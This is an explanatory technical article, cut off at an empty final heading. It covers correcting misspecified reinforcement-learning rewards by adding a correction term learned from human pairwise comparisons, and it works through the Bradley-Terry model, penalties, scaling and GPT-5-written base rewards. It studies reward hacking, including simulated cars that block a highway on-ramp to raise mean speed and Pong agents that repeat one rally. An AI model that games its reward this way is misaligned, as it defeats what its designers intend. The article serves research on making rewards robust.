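# Correcting a reward model with human pairwise comparisons

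## Reward models, comparisons and rewards that are partly wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores each step, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns a higher total score. Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. If a behaviour earns a high reward without achieving what the designers care about, training still shifts the agent towards it.

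One way to correct a faulty reward function is to leave it unchanged and add a second function, which a learning algorithm fits to people's judgments of which of two behaviours is better. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for robot control. At about the same time, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposed it for simulated tasks in which the existing function leads to bad behaviour. The existing function is the base reward ("prior" or "proxy" reward in the two papers), the learned one is the correction term, and their sum is the corrected reward. The ground-truth reward is the function that would express what the person wants, which nobody has outside simulations.

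### The traffic task

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies a simulated highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. A learning algorithm drives a few automated cars. At each step it receives the position and speed of those cars and their immediate neighbours, and sets each automated car's acceleration. The policy is the rule that turns these observations into actions.

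A trajectory is one full run from start to end, which lasts 300 steps in the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use. A segment is a short stretch of a run. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards. Many methods discount rewards, so a reward counts for slightly less with every step of delay. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

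The designer of the traffic system wants short journeys but rewards the mean speed of all cars, which seems equivalent. Pan and colleagues trained policies on this base reward with neural networks of different sizes. The smaller networks learned to merge the automated cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. The larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp and leave them there.

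Blocking the ramp can give a higher mean speed than merging. Suppose eighteen cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge and everyone then drives at 20 metres per second, the mean speed is 20. If the two stand still and the other eighteen drive at 25, the mean is 22.5, although two cars never arrive. Mean speed is still a sensible guide to most driving, because it ranks flowing traffic above a jam and penalises needless braking. It fails on one manoeuvre, blocking the ramp, which the more capable networks found.

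The traffic reward was one of nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built across four environments. Some gave too little weight to a legitimate concern, such as avoiding hard acceleration. Others replaced the intended quantity with a different one, such as commute time with speed, or measured the right quantity over too small an area. Only five of the nine flaws ended up making the agent do worse by the ground-truth reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. An error in a reward function matters to the extent that optimisation leads the agent to behaviour that the function scores wrongly.

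### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores high on the reward it was trained on but does badly by the ground-truth reward. The term has proved difficult to define precisely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected ground-truth return. If policies may choose actions at random, and all such policies are allowed, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards gives everything the same score or, as later authors gloss the result, when the proxy is a rescaled copy of the ground-truth reward. Practically every imperfect reward is therefore hackable, so the definition does not help a designer tell a serviceable reward from a bad one.

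Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a reference policy, meaning an existing policy that is acceptable but usually not optimal. (They call it the "base policy"; it is unrelated to the base reward.) They require the proxy to correlate positively with the ground-truth reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with a lower ground-truth return than the reference policy has. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would take for a proxy, such as minus the true reward, which would also produce terrible behaviour if optimised. The comparison with the reference policy means that merely mediocre results do not count as hacking.

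In the traffic task, the reference policy is a model of human driving. Under it, higher mean speed correlates with shorter commutes because human drivers do not park on the ramp. Optimisation takes the agent into states that the reference policy rarely reaches, where the correlation no longer holds. Pan and colleagues had earlier measured a negative correlation for this same pair of rewards, the only negative one among their environments. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on agents in training. How well a proxy tracks the true reward depends on whose behaviour is measured, and a check on ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem with mean speed.

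Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy. The penalty restrains the agent but doesn't correct the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also object that it limits performance when the reference policy is poor. Correcting the reward function requires new information about what people want, and comparisons are a way to collect it with little effort.

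### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person who can't say how many points a merge deserves can often say which of two merges was better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores. Their labellers watched two clips of one to two seconds each, then judged one better, the two equal, or the pair incomparable. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs. Labellers took three to five seconds per answer on average.

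Turning such answers into a reward function requires an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(A) for the return of behaviour A and R(B) for that of B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two returns are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's return is higher by 1, the predicted chance is about 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, because the gap in points between two players determines the predicted odds of a win.

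The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. As Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, this means comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training on them. They also changed the formula, because the original implies that people almost never choose the wrong clip when the other is far better. People actually make mistakes at some steady rate, so the revised formula assumes that one answer in ten is random.

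The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. To fit it, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −Σ [ m · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − m) · log P(B preferred to A) ].

The sum runs over all recorded pairs, and m is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the model gives A an 88% chance. The pair then adds about 0.13 to the loss if the person chose A, and about 2.13 if the person chose B. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two returns is also about seven times as large if the person chose B. Without the minus sign, minimising the formula would drive the model towards wrong predictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print the loss without the sign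 but describe it as something to minimise, so the omission is presumably a mistake.

The two 2025 papers differ in what they have people compare. Cao and colleagues follow the common practice of showing short segments, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use whole trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices between segments followed regret, roughly how far a behaviour falls short of the best available, more closely than they followed summed reward. In the traffic task, a short clip might mislead because two seconds of fast highway traffic look fine whether or not a queue is growing on the ramp. The drawback of whole trajectories is that a single answer covers 300 steps and gives little indication of which step was at fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this accounts for some of the noise in their results.

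Fitting the model once is seldom enough. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy against the current reward model.
2. The system draws pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model is refitted to all the comparisons gathered so far, and the agent goes on training against the new version.

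With 700 human comparisons per task, this loop came close to ordinary training on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder, and results with 5,500 comparisons ranged from better than ordinary training to failing to pass the first level. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons did not cover the behaviour that training later produced. A reward learned from people can therefore be partly wrong in the same way as one an engineer wrote, and for a similar reason.

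Many of these systems train an ensemble, which is several copies of the reward model with different starting weights. Christiano et al. and Cao et al. both use three copies. The copies' predictions tend to agree where the comparisons determine the reward and to differ where they do not, so the disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. The systems use the average prediction as the reward.

Much of the published evidence comes from a scripted labeller, a program that answers comparisons in a person's place by looking up the ground-truth reward. This makes large experiments affordable, but it also makes the method look somewhat better than it would with human labellers. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on one task where human comparisons were more useful.

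The same mathematics applies to language models. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each complete answer a single score, which replaces the return.

### Three ways to use a base reward

A designer who has a base reward and a batch of new comparisons has three options. One is full retraining, which ignores the base reward and learns a complete reward model from the comparisons alone. This avoids inheriting the base reward's mistakes, but the designer must pay people to teach the model again what the base reward already captured, such as that moving traffic is better than a jam.

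Fine-tuning continues to train the base reward model's own weights on the comparisons, so it can't be used on a handwritten formula such as mean speed, which has no weights to adjust. Even with a trainable base reward, fine-tuning can work poorly. Cao and colleagues learned a base reward from demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pressing a button, then fine-tuned that model on comparisons. The robot's success rate levelled off at 20%. When they froze the same base reward and learned a correction on top of it, the rate reached 100%. They blame the abrupt switch from one training objective to another, which they say degrades what the network had already learned. This result covers one task and one kind of base reward, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning fails in general, but it does show that fine-tuning can lose what was useful in the original weights.

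The remaining option freezes the base reward, learns only the correction term, and trains the agent on their sum. Where the correction is zero, the agent receives the base reward unchanged. In the traffic task, a good correction might do little more than penalise cars that wait on the ramp when they could merge. This method uses only the base reward's numerical output, so the base reward can be a formula, code or another neural network.

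All three options produce a reward function, unlike methods in which a person corrects the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a flawed reward, but its labeller watches a segment, picks a moment, and shows what the agent should have done instead. The algorithm then adjusts its estimates of how much each action is worth until the labeller's action beats every alternative by a set margin, while continuing to train on the flawed reward. This corrects the agent's estimates but leaves the reward function unchanged. The labeller also needs some idea of the right action at that moment, whereas comparing only requires recognising the better result.

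### Origins

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952, long before reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed that it could train deep neural networks on tasks as complex as Atari games. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The setting the engineer had in mind contained no lava, so the reward carries no information about it, and a cautious robot goes around it. The method collects no comparisons, and it assumes that the reward works well in the setting for which the engineer wrote it. Mean speed does not meet this assumption, because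 the blocked ramp appears in the task the reward was meant for.

The idea of adding a learned part to a fixed one came from robotics. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to add corrections to the actions of imperfect robot controllers. This solved long tasks with rare rewards where learning from scratch had failed. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) likewise adds the output of a learned policy to that of a hand-designed controller. Cao and colleagues cite this work as their model, but they add the learned part to the reward instead of the action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues arrived at the same method through studying reward hacking, and they concentrate on base rewards that, like mean speed, cause a capable agent to behave very differently from what was intended.

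## How a correction is added to a base reward and fitted

When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives

corrected reward = r₀(s, a) + g(s, a),

where r₀ is the base reward and g is the correction term. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, this form rules out no ground-truth reward, because g can always equal the ground-truth reward minus the base reward. The designer is betting that this difference is simpler than the whole reward, so that fewer comparisons are enough to learn it.

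Returns split in the same way. Write R₀(A) for the return of behaviour A under the base reward, and g(A) for the sum of the correction over A's steps. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [R₀(A) − R₀(B)] + [g(A) − g(B)] ).

The base reward never changes, so the first bracket is a known number for each pair before fitting starts, and only the second bracket has to be learned. Statisticians call such a known term an offset. A logistic regression normally estimates a coefficient for every input, but it fixes an offset's coefficient at 1. If g is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the time cars spend waiting on the ramp, fitting it is a logistic regression with an offset. If g is a neural network, the loss and the offset stay the same, but training may not find the best solution. If r₀ is set to zero everywhere, the offset disappears and the method becomes full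 retraining.

Both 2025 papers repeat the fit as new comparisons arrive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with g at zero, so the first policy comes from the base reward alone. In each round they discard the previous correction and fit a new, randomly initialized network to all the comparisons collected so far. Cao and colleagues keep training the same networks. Their agent also learns from stored experience, so they recompute the corrected reward of every stored step after each update.

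### One pair worked by hand

Suppose the base reward gives A a return of 3 and B a return of 1, and g is still zero. The offset is 2, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers A. If the person prefers B, the loss is 2.13, as in the earlier example.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between the two corrected returns is P(A preferred to B) − m, where m is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. In this example the person chose B and the derivative is 0.88, so gradient descent lowers g(A) and raises g(B). If the person had chosen A, the derivative would have been −0.12, and the update would have been smaller and in the other direction. Most of the change in the correction therefore comes from comparisons that contradict the base reward. Full retraining has no offset and starts from a predicted chance of about 50%, so the derivative initially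 has a size of about 0.5 for every answer, including answers that the base reward would have predicted.

With only this one comparison and no constraint on g, the loss keeps falling toward zero as g(B) − g(A) grows, so the correction grows without limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed such unbounded updates in a small grid world, where the updates led the agent to overvalue whatever the reference policy had done. The correction stays finite if people disagree about which answer is better. If six out of ten people prefer B, the best fit predicts a 60% preference for B. That requires a corrected difference of 0.41 in B's favour, so the correction has to shift the original difference by 2.41.

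The usual restraint is a penalty on large corrections. Adding 0.1 times the sum of their squares gives

log(1 + e^(2 + g(A) − g(B))) + 0.1 · (g(A)² + g(B)²).

At the minimum, the gradients of the comparison term and the penalty cancel, so 0.2 · g(B) = P(A preferred to B), and g(A) = −g(B). The solution is g(B) = 1.45 and g(A) = −1.45. The corrected returns are 1.55 for A and 2.45 for B, which raises the predicted chance that a person prefers B from 12% to 71%. The table shows how the result depends on the answers.

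| Answers | g(A) | g(B) | Corrected return of A | Corrected return of B | Predicted chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 12% |
| One for A | +0.33 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 7% |
| One for B | −1.45 | +1.45 | 1.55 | 2.45 | 71% |
| Ten for B | −2.48 | +2.48 | 0.52 | 3.48 | 95% |

Lowering A's return by 2.9 or raising B's by 2.9 would fit the comparison just as well as splitting the change between them. The penalty leads to an even split because that has the smallest sum of squares. How the change is split affects what the agent does next. If a third behaviour, C, has a base return of 2 and has not been compared with any other, then after the even split B has the highest corrected return, 2.45, and the agent chooses B. If the whole change had been subtracted from A, the returns would be 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the agent would try C. Hatgis-Kessell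 and colleagues favour lowering the return of the rejected behaviour, with penalties that act on only some pairs.

### From a whole run to single steps

In practice g assigns a number to each step, and g(A) is the total. Apart from discounting, the training signal from one comparison is equally strong at every step of a behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discount by 1% per step, so the signal at the last of 300 steps in a traffic run is only about 5% as strong as at the first. Their scripted labeller applies the same discount, so late steps also have less influence on its answers.

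The correction singles out particular steps only when the algorithm combines many comparisons. Ordinary highway cruising appears in both preferred and rejected runs, so the upward and downward changes to its correction roughly cancel. Waiting on the ramp appears mostly in rejected runs, so the downward changes add up. With a neural network, each change also affects similar steps that no comparison covered. This is useful if those steps share the fault, but it means g may not stay at zero where there is no evidence.

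A penalty on the square of each step's correction favours small corrections spread over many steps, even when only one manoeuvre needs correcting. Suppose a segment of 50 steps needs a total correction of −1.45. If it is spread evenly, each step gets −0.029 and the squares add up to 0.04. If it is all placed on one step, the square is 2.1, fifty times as large. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead square the total correction over a trajectory, as in the worked pair, so their penalty is the same however the correction is distributed over the steps.

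### The penalty as a belief about the base reward

Cao and colleagues derive the squared penalty from Bayes' rule. They look for the reward function r that is most probable given the comparisons D:

log p(r | D) = log p(D | r) + log p(r) + constant.

The term log p(D | r) is the log-probability of the recorded answers under the Bradley-Terry model, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The term log p(r) expresses what the designer believed before seeing any answers. Cao and colleagues assume a normal distribution centred on the base reward. If δ is its standard deviation, then, up to a constant,

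log p(r) = −(r − r₀)² / (2δ²) = −g² / (2δ²).

Maximising the sum is the same as minimising

cross-entropy loss + g² / (2δ²).

The derivation in Appendix A.1 of the paper contains a sign error. Its second line adds the squared term instead of subtracting it, which would make a reward more probable the further it is from the base reward. The next line has the correct sign, so the error does not affect the result.

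The derivation ties the strength of the penalty to how far the designer trusts the base reward. A factor of 0.1 corresponds to δ² = 5, or a δ of about 2.2, which in the worked pair means believing that the base reward typically misjudges a return by about 2.2. A designer who trusted the base reward twice as much would halve δ, which multiplies the penalty by four. The same single answer would then leave A ahead, with a predicted chance of 61%, and reversing the ranking would take more answers. The designer supplies only one reward function and one number for how far to trust it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count this as an advantage of the additive form, because people find it hard to specify a full probability distribution over reward functions.

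A single δ describes most faulty rewards only crudely, including mean speed. A δ small enough to preserve what mean speed gets right about ordinary driving makes its errors on the ramp hard to correct, but a δ large enough to correct them also allows changes everywhere else.

When the loss is an average over comparisons, as in the paper by Cao and colleagues, the penalty has to be divided by the number of comparisons to have the same effect as it would with a summed loss. In Bayes' rule, the evidence from separate comparisons adds up while the prior belief counts once, which is why ten answers outweighed the penalty in the table. The paper's printed objective omits this division, but this doesn't affect its experiments because they use a fixed limit on the size of g instead of the penalty.

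### Units

The Bradley-Terry model treats A's return minus B's as the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, that a person prefers A to B. A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Designers choose the units of a base reward for convenience, so those units may be unrelated to how consistently people choose.

The units of the base reward matter once it becomes an offset, although they don't affect which policy is best when an agent trains on the base reward alone. Suppose the returns of 3 and 1 in the worked pair came from speeds in metres per second, and an engineer switches to kilometres per hour. The returns become 10.8 and 3.6, the offset grows from 2 to 7.2, and the model now predicts a 99.9% chance that a person prefers A. If the person prefers B and the penalty is the same as before, the fit gives g(B) = −g(A) = 3.28. The corrected reward still ranks A first, with a predicted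 chance of 66%, whereas the same answer reversed the ranking when speeds were in metres per second.

The appropriate scale also depends on the people comparing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues vary the reliability of their scripted labeller by dividing every difference in return by a number called the temperature. Doubling the temperature halves the differences, so a labeller who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time now does so only 75% of the time. If the base reward r₀ is identical to the ground-truth reward and the labellers' temperature is 2, the best-fitting correction is −½r₀ at every step. The corrected reward, ½r₀, leads to the same best policy as r₀, so the correction does no harm if the network learns it exactly. However, learning it uses up comparisons, and any inaccuracy adds errors to a reward that had none.

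One remedy would be to fit a multiplier for the base reward together with g, which would turn the offset into an ordinary input with its own coefficient. Neither paper does this. Cao and colleagues instead limit the correction and rescale the base reward.

### A limit on the size of the correction

Cao and colleagues pass the output of g through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The corrected reward of a step therefore differs from the base reward by at most 1. Over a segment of H steps, the total correction lies between −H and H, so it can shift the difference between two segments by at most 2H. Their segments have 50 steps, so the limit is 100. If the base reward ranks the wrong segment higher by more than 100, no number of comparisons can reverse the ranking.

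A correction limited by tanh cannot fix an average error of more than 2 per step. In the earlier illustration, blocking the ramp gave a mean speed of 22.5 metres per second and merging gave 20. If that gap lasted for the whole run, it would be 2.5 per step, and the correction could not make merging the better choice. Dividing the base reward by 10 would reduce the gap to 0.25, well below the limit of 2.

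Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reimplemented the method of Cao and colleagues as a baseline for their tasks. They describe applying the tanh but do not mention rescaling the base reward. They attribute the baseline's weak results to poor exploration, which they illustrate convincingly in the grid world. The tanh's limit on g could also have contributed in tasks whose base rewards have a larger scale.

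The tanh restrains g differently from the squared penalty, although Cao and colleagues present it as a substitute. Under the penalty, each further increase in the size of g adds more to the loss than the last. The tanh adds nothing to the loss within its range, so its nearest Bayesian equivalent is a belief that all corrections between −1 and 1 are equally likely and larger ones are impossible. For two segments of 50 steps, a single answer can therefore keep pushing the totals towards −50 and 50, whereas the penalty in the worked pair stopped them at −1.45 and 1.45. In practice, training may end before the totals get that far. The tanh prevents extreme values at single steps but does little to stop the network from overfitting to a few answers.

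### Rescaling the base reward

Because g is confined to a fixed range, the base reward needs a comparable scale. If it is much larger, the correction cannot repair it, and if it is much smaller, the correction overwhelms it. Cao and colleagues describe their rescaling in two ways. According to the main text, they subtract the mean of the base reward and divide by its standard deviation, both estimated during training. According to Appendix B.3, they subtract nothing and divide by the standard deviation only when it exceeds 1. They add there that this step changed none of the reported experiments, since the base rewards were already on the scale of the correction.

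Subtracting the mean does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length. It could change the agent's behavior in tasks where episodes can end early, because a mostly negative reward encourages the agent to end them sooner. The main simulated tasks in the paper run for a fixed 500 or 1,000 steps, so this effect does not occur there.

The division matters more. Many of the paper's base rewards are negated distances, such as the distance between the robot's hand and a button. Suppose such a reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and averages 0.1 more per step in one 50-step segment than in another. Under the appendix's rule, the reward is unchanged and the offset is 5, so a correction of just over 0.05 per step, with opposite signs in the two segments, reverses the ranking. Under the main text's rule, the reward becomes ten times larger and the offset is 50, so the correction must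 exceed 0.5 per step, which makes the same base reward much harder to override.

The two descriptions cannot both be right for the same runs unless the standard deviation was 1. The appendix is probably the accurate one, since it lists the range of each base reward and gives reasons for the rule. Its rule protects only against base rewards that are too large. A base reward with a very small scale is left unchanged, so the correction can outweigh it, and the method then comes close to full retraining.

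Under either rule, the base reward also shifts slightly during training, although the formula suggests it is fixed, because the estimated standard deviation changes as the agent gathers experience. To keep rewards consistent, the program stores each step's rescaled base reward when the agent takes the step, and reuses it whenever it recomputes the corrected reward.

### What the correction takes as input

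Cao and colleagues give the network three inputs: the state, the action and the base reward's value at that step. In most of their tasks, the state and action already determine the third input, but including it makes some corrections much easier to learn. A correction that halves the base reward, such as the one needed for less reliable labellers, is a simple function of that reward but may be a complicated function of a robot's joint positions.

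The same applies to a base reward with the wrong sign. If r₀ is the negative of a good reward, the correction −2r₀ restores the original. Cao and colleagues tested a negated base reward on the button-pressing task. At first the corrected reward came mainly from the misleading base, but within 50,000 steps its rankings agreed almost perfectly with the ground truth, and the correction outweighed the base from then on. They explain that the network learned to associate low base values with preferred behaviour. The small scale of the base reward must have helped too, since a correction limited to 1 could not have outweighed a base reward of 10. None of their ablations removes the third input, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

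In experiments where the robot sees its surroundings through a camera, Cao and colleagues calculate the base reward from the position of the robot's hand and the object's starting position. Including the base reward as an extra input can therefore give the network information that it might otherwise have to work out from the image.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave out the base value and add the next state, so their correction has the form g(s, a, s′). In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so adding it makes no difference in principle. On a highway, whether a car merges from the ramp depends partly on the gap that other drivers leave. Two cars may accelerate identically from the same position and only one get through, but a correction based on just the state and action has to treat both attempts alike. It could, one step later, reward a car for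 being on the highway, but it would then keep rewarding the car for staying there. A correction based on transitions can reward the moment of joining.

If corrections are simpler than whole rewards, smaller networks might be enough to represent them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered networks with three or five hidden layers of 256 or 512 units, and chose between them by their loss on comparisons held back from training. In the traffic task, they used three layers of 256 units for the correction and five of 512 for a complete reward. In a pandemic simulation, the correction had the wider network, and in the other two tasks both networks were the same size. This is weak evidence either way, because they compared only a few sizes and a large network can also represent a simple function. The selection also relied on behaviour from an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, which designers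 outside a simulation would not have.

### Weighted sums of two rewards

An older way to combine a base reward with comparisons treats them as separate objectives. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on a baseline reward and then collect comparisons between pairs of trajectories. From these they train a reward estimator and look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on the other. They collected comparisons from real people and used them to train a policy for social navigation, in which a robot has to move among pedestrians. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple version of the combined reward:

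combined reward = environment reward + λ · learned human reward,

where the designer chooses λ to set the strength of the human preferences.

Adding a learned reward to the base reward with a weight λ has the same form as the corrected reward, apart from the weight, but the result depends on how the learned reward was fitted. If it is fitted to the comparisons alone, without the base reward as an offset, then in the worked pair, with one answer for B and the same penalty, the learned reward is −0.82 for A and +0.82 for B. Adding these to the base returns with a weight of 1 gives 2.18 for A and 1.82 for B, so A still ranks first. The ranking reverses only if λ is above about 1.22, and the fit does not indicate that value. When the person agrees with the base reward, a separate fit counts the same preference twice. It increases A's lead by 1.63, while the fit with an offset increases it by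 0.66.

A weight makes sense when the two rewards stand for different things that both matter. A delivery robot, for example, should reach its destination and also avoid making pedestrians uncomfortable. An operator must decide how much delay to accept for a little more comfort, and may want several policies to choose from. In the traffic task, the base reward, mean speed, is a faulty attempt to express the same goal that people judge by. There is no trade-off to make, and giving mean speed a fixed share of the total reward preserves its error.

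Cao and colleagues are only partly right that learning a correction removes the need to tune a weight by hand, which they cite as a drawback of the approach taken by Marta and colleagues. The designer no longer sets an explicit weight, but still decides how far to trust the base reward by choosing its scale, the penalty and the limit on g. Changing any of these changes how much evidence it takes to overrule the base reward, as the switch to kilometres per hour showed for scale.

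## What the base reward contributes

A base reward gives the fit a starting estimate of what people want, so the comparisons are needed only to correct it. It also guides the agent until there are enough comparisons to train it on anything else, and so shapes the early behaviour that people compare. A reward can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other, as mean speed is in the traffic task.

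Cao and colleagues tested base rewards from three sources: a person, a language model and demonstrations.

### Where the base rewards came from

Most of the tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of simulated table-top jobs for a robot arm. The handwritten reward for these jobs is the negated sum of two distances:

r₀ = −(distance from hand to object) − (distance from object to goal).

The reward is −0.5 when the hand is 30 cm from an object that is 20 cm from its goal, and it approaches 0 as the arm brings the object into place. The formula doesn't specify how to turn a lock or pull a door. For the two walking tasks, the handwritten reward only penalises a torso that is not upright. When the robot works from camera images, the program doesn't have the object's current position, so the rule is cruder still. The reward is −1 whenever the hand leaves a region covering the path from its starting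 point to the object's starting point and then to the goal.

For the second set of base rewards, Cao and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5 a description of the task and the definitions of its states and actions. GPT-5 wrote reward functions as code. Out of five candidates they kept what they call the "best-executing one" and froze it. In Sweep-into, the arm has to push an object into a hole, and for the camera version they selected

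r₀ = 2 · (0.1 · progress to the goal + 0.9 · progress to the object's starting point) − 1.

The hand's progress is 0 where it starts and 1 when it arrives, and the code keeps the bracket between 0 and 1. Suppose the hand's starting point, the object and the goal are all equally far apart. The hand then earns −1 at its starting point, 0.8 at the object's starting point and −0.8 at the goal. The function therefore rewards the hand for reaching the object but penalises it for then pushing the object to the goal. A correction between −1 and 1 can shift the difference between two steps by up to 2, so it can reverse the 1.6 gap between the object's starting point and the goal, with at most 0.4 to spare.

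The last set of base rewards comes from Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's. Cao and colleagues ran AIRL for a million steps per task and then froze the resulting reward. The demonstrations came from an agent they had already trained on the ground-truth reward, with 50 episodes for each task without images. They also kept the AIRL reward from a point when the agent trained alongside it succeeded in all its evaluation runs. This is a reasonable way to study how useful an inferred reward is as a base, but anyone with the same demonstrator and AIRL agent would already have a policy that can do the task.

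### A plausible reward for walking

The code that GPT-5 wrote for Walker-walk shows how a sensible-looking reward can go wrong. The task is to make a simulated two-legged figure walk at a target speed. If posture and speed are both measured from 0 to 1, the ground-truth reward is

posture · (1 + 5 · speed) / 6.

The ground-truth reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term, so an upright figure that does not move earns only a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's function uses much the same terms, two for posture and one for speed, but adds them, so standing still earns half the maximum. Its speed term also hardly rises at low speeds, whereas the ground-truth reward rises steadily from the first movement.

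The table compares three behaviours under a simplified version of GPT-5's function, weighted half on posture and half on speed. The speed term is counted as zero for slow steps.

| Behaviour | Posture | Speed | Ground-truth reward | Simplified GPT-5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| First clumsy steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Walking at the target speed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

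Both rewards rank proper walking highest, so a check on finished behaviour would find nothing wrong. They differ in how they score the clumsy walking that a beginner has to go through first. Over a segment of 50 steps, GPT-5's reward scores standing still 5 points higher than clumsy walking, which a correction of just over 0.05 per step can reverse. That correction is easy to express, but some of the 500 comparisons available for this task go towards undoing the base reward's preference.

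Cao and colleagues say this is why the agent learned more slowly with GPT-5's code than with the handwritten reward, which in their view neither encourages nor discourages forward motion. The explanation is plausible, but the two rewards differ less than they suggest, because a clumsy step usually tilts the torso, which lowers the handwritten reward too.

A few recorded comparisons might have exposed the fault before training. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also adds a learned correction to code from a language model, but it selects the candidate that correctly predicts the largest share of recorded comparisons. This takes no extra training run. In the paper's example, a robot has to hammer in a nail. Selecting by task completion favours code that puts most of its weight on the nail's position, and the robot may then learn to strike with the handle. In Walker-walk, every comparison in which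 a labeller preferred clumsy steps to standing still would have counted against GPT-5's function. The drawback is that the base no longer stays fixed, because *CoRe* revises the code several times during training. Its labeller is also a model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which watches videos of the two segments.

### The baseline and the training loop

Cao and colleagues used *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) as a baseline. *PEBBLE* is a form of full retraining designed to need fewer comparisons, and it changes the loop of Christiano and colleagues in two places.

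Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour. PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic, which also learns from stored experience and so learns more from each step. Cao and colleagues adopted PEBBLE's method of recalculating stored rewards.

The other change concerns the start of training. An untrained agent moves at random, and a person can learn little from two clips of random twitching. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase without comparisons, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

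exploration reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states).

The base reward is low for a state close to many earlier ones and high for a state far from all of them, so the agent has moved through a wide range of situations by the time the labeller sees any clips.

Cao and colleagues keep PEBBLE's design but add the base reward and leave out the exploration phase. In the Meta-World tasks, the program draws 50 pairs of segments from stored experience every 5,000 steps. A scripted labeller compares the segments in each pair, and the program then trains the correction and the policy further. Button-press, Door-open and Door-unlock each have a budget of 5,000 comparisons, which lasts for 500,000 steps at this rate. Sweep-into has 10,000. The walking tasks have far fewer, with 1,000 for the four-legged Quadruped-walk and 500 for Walker-walk.

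### Which source worked best

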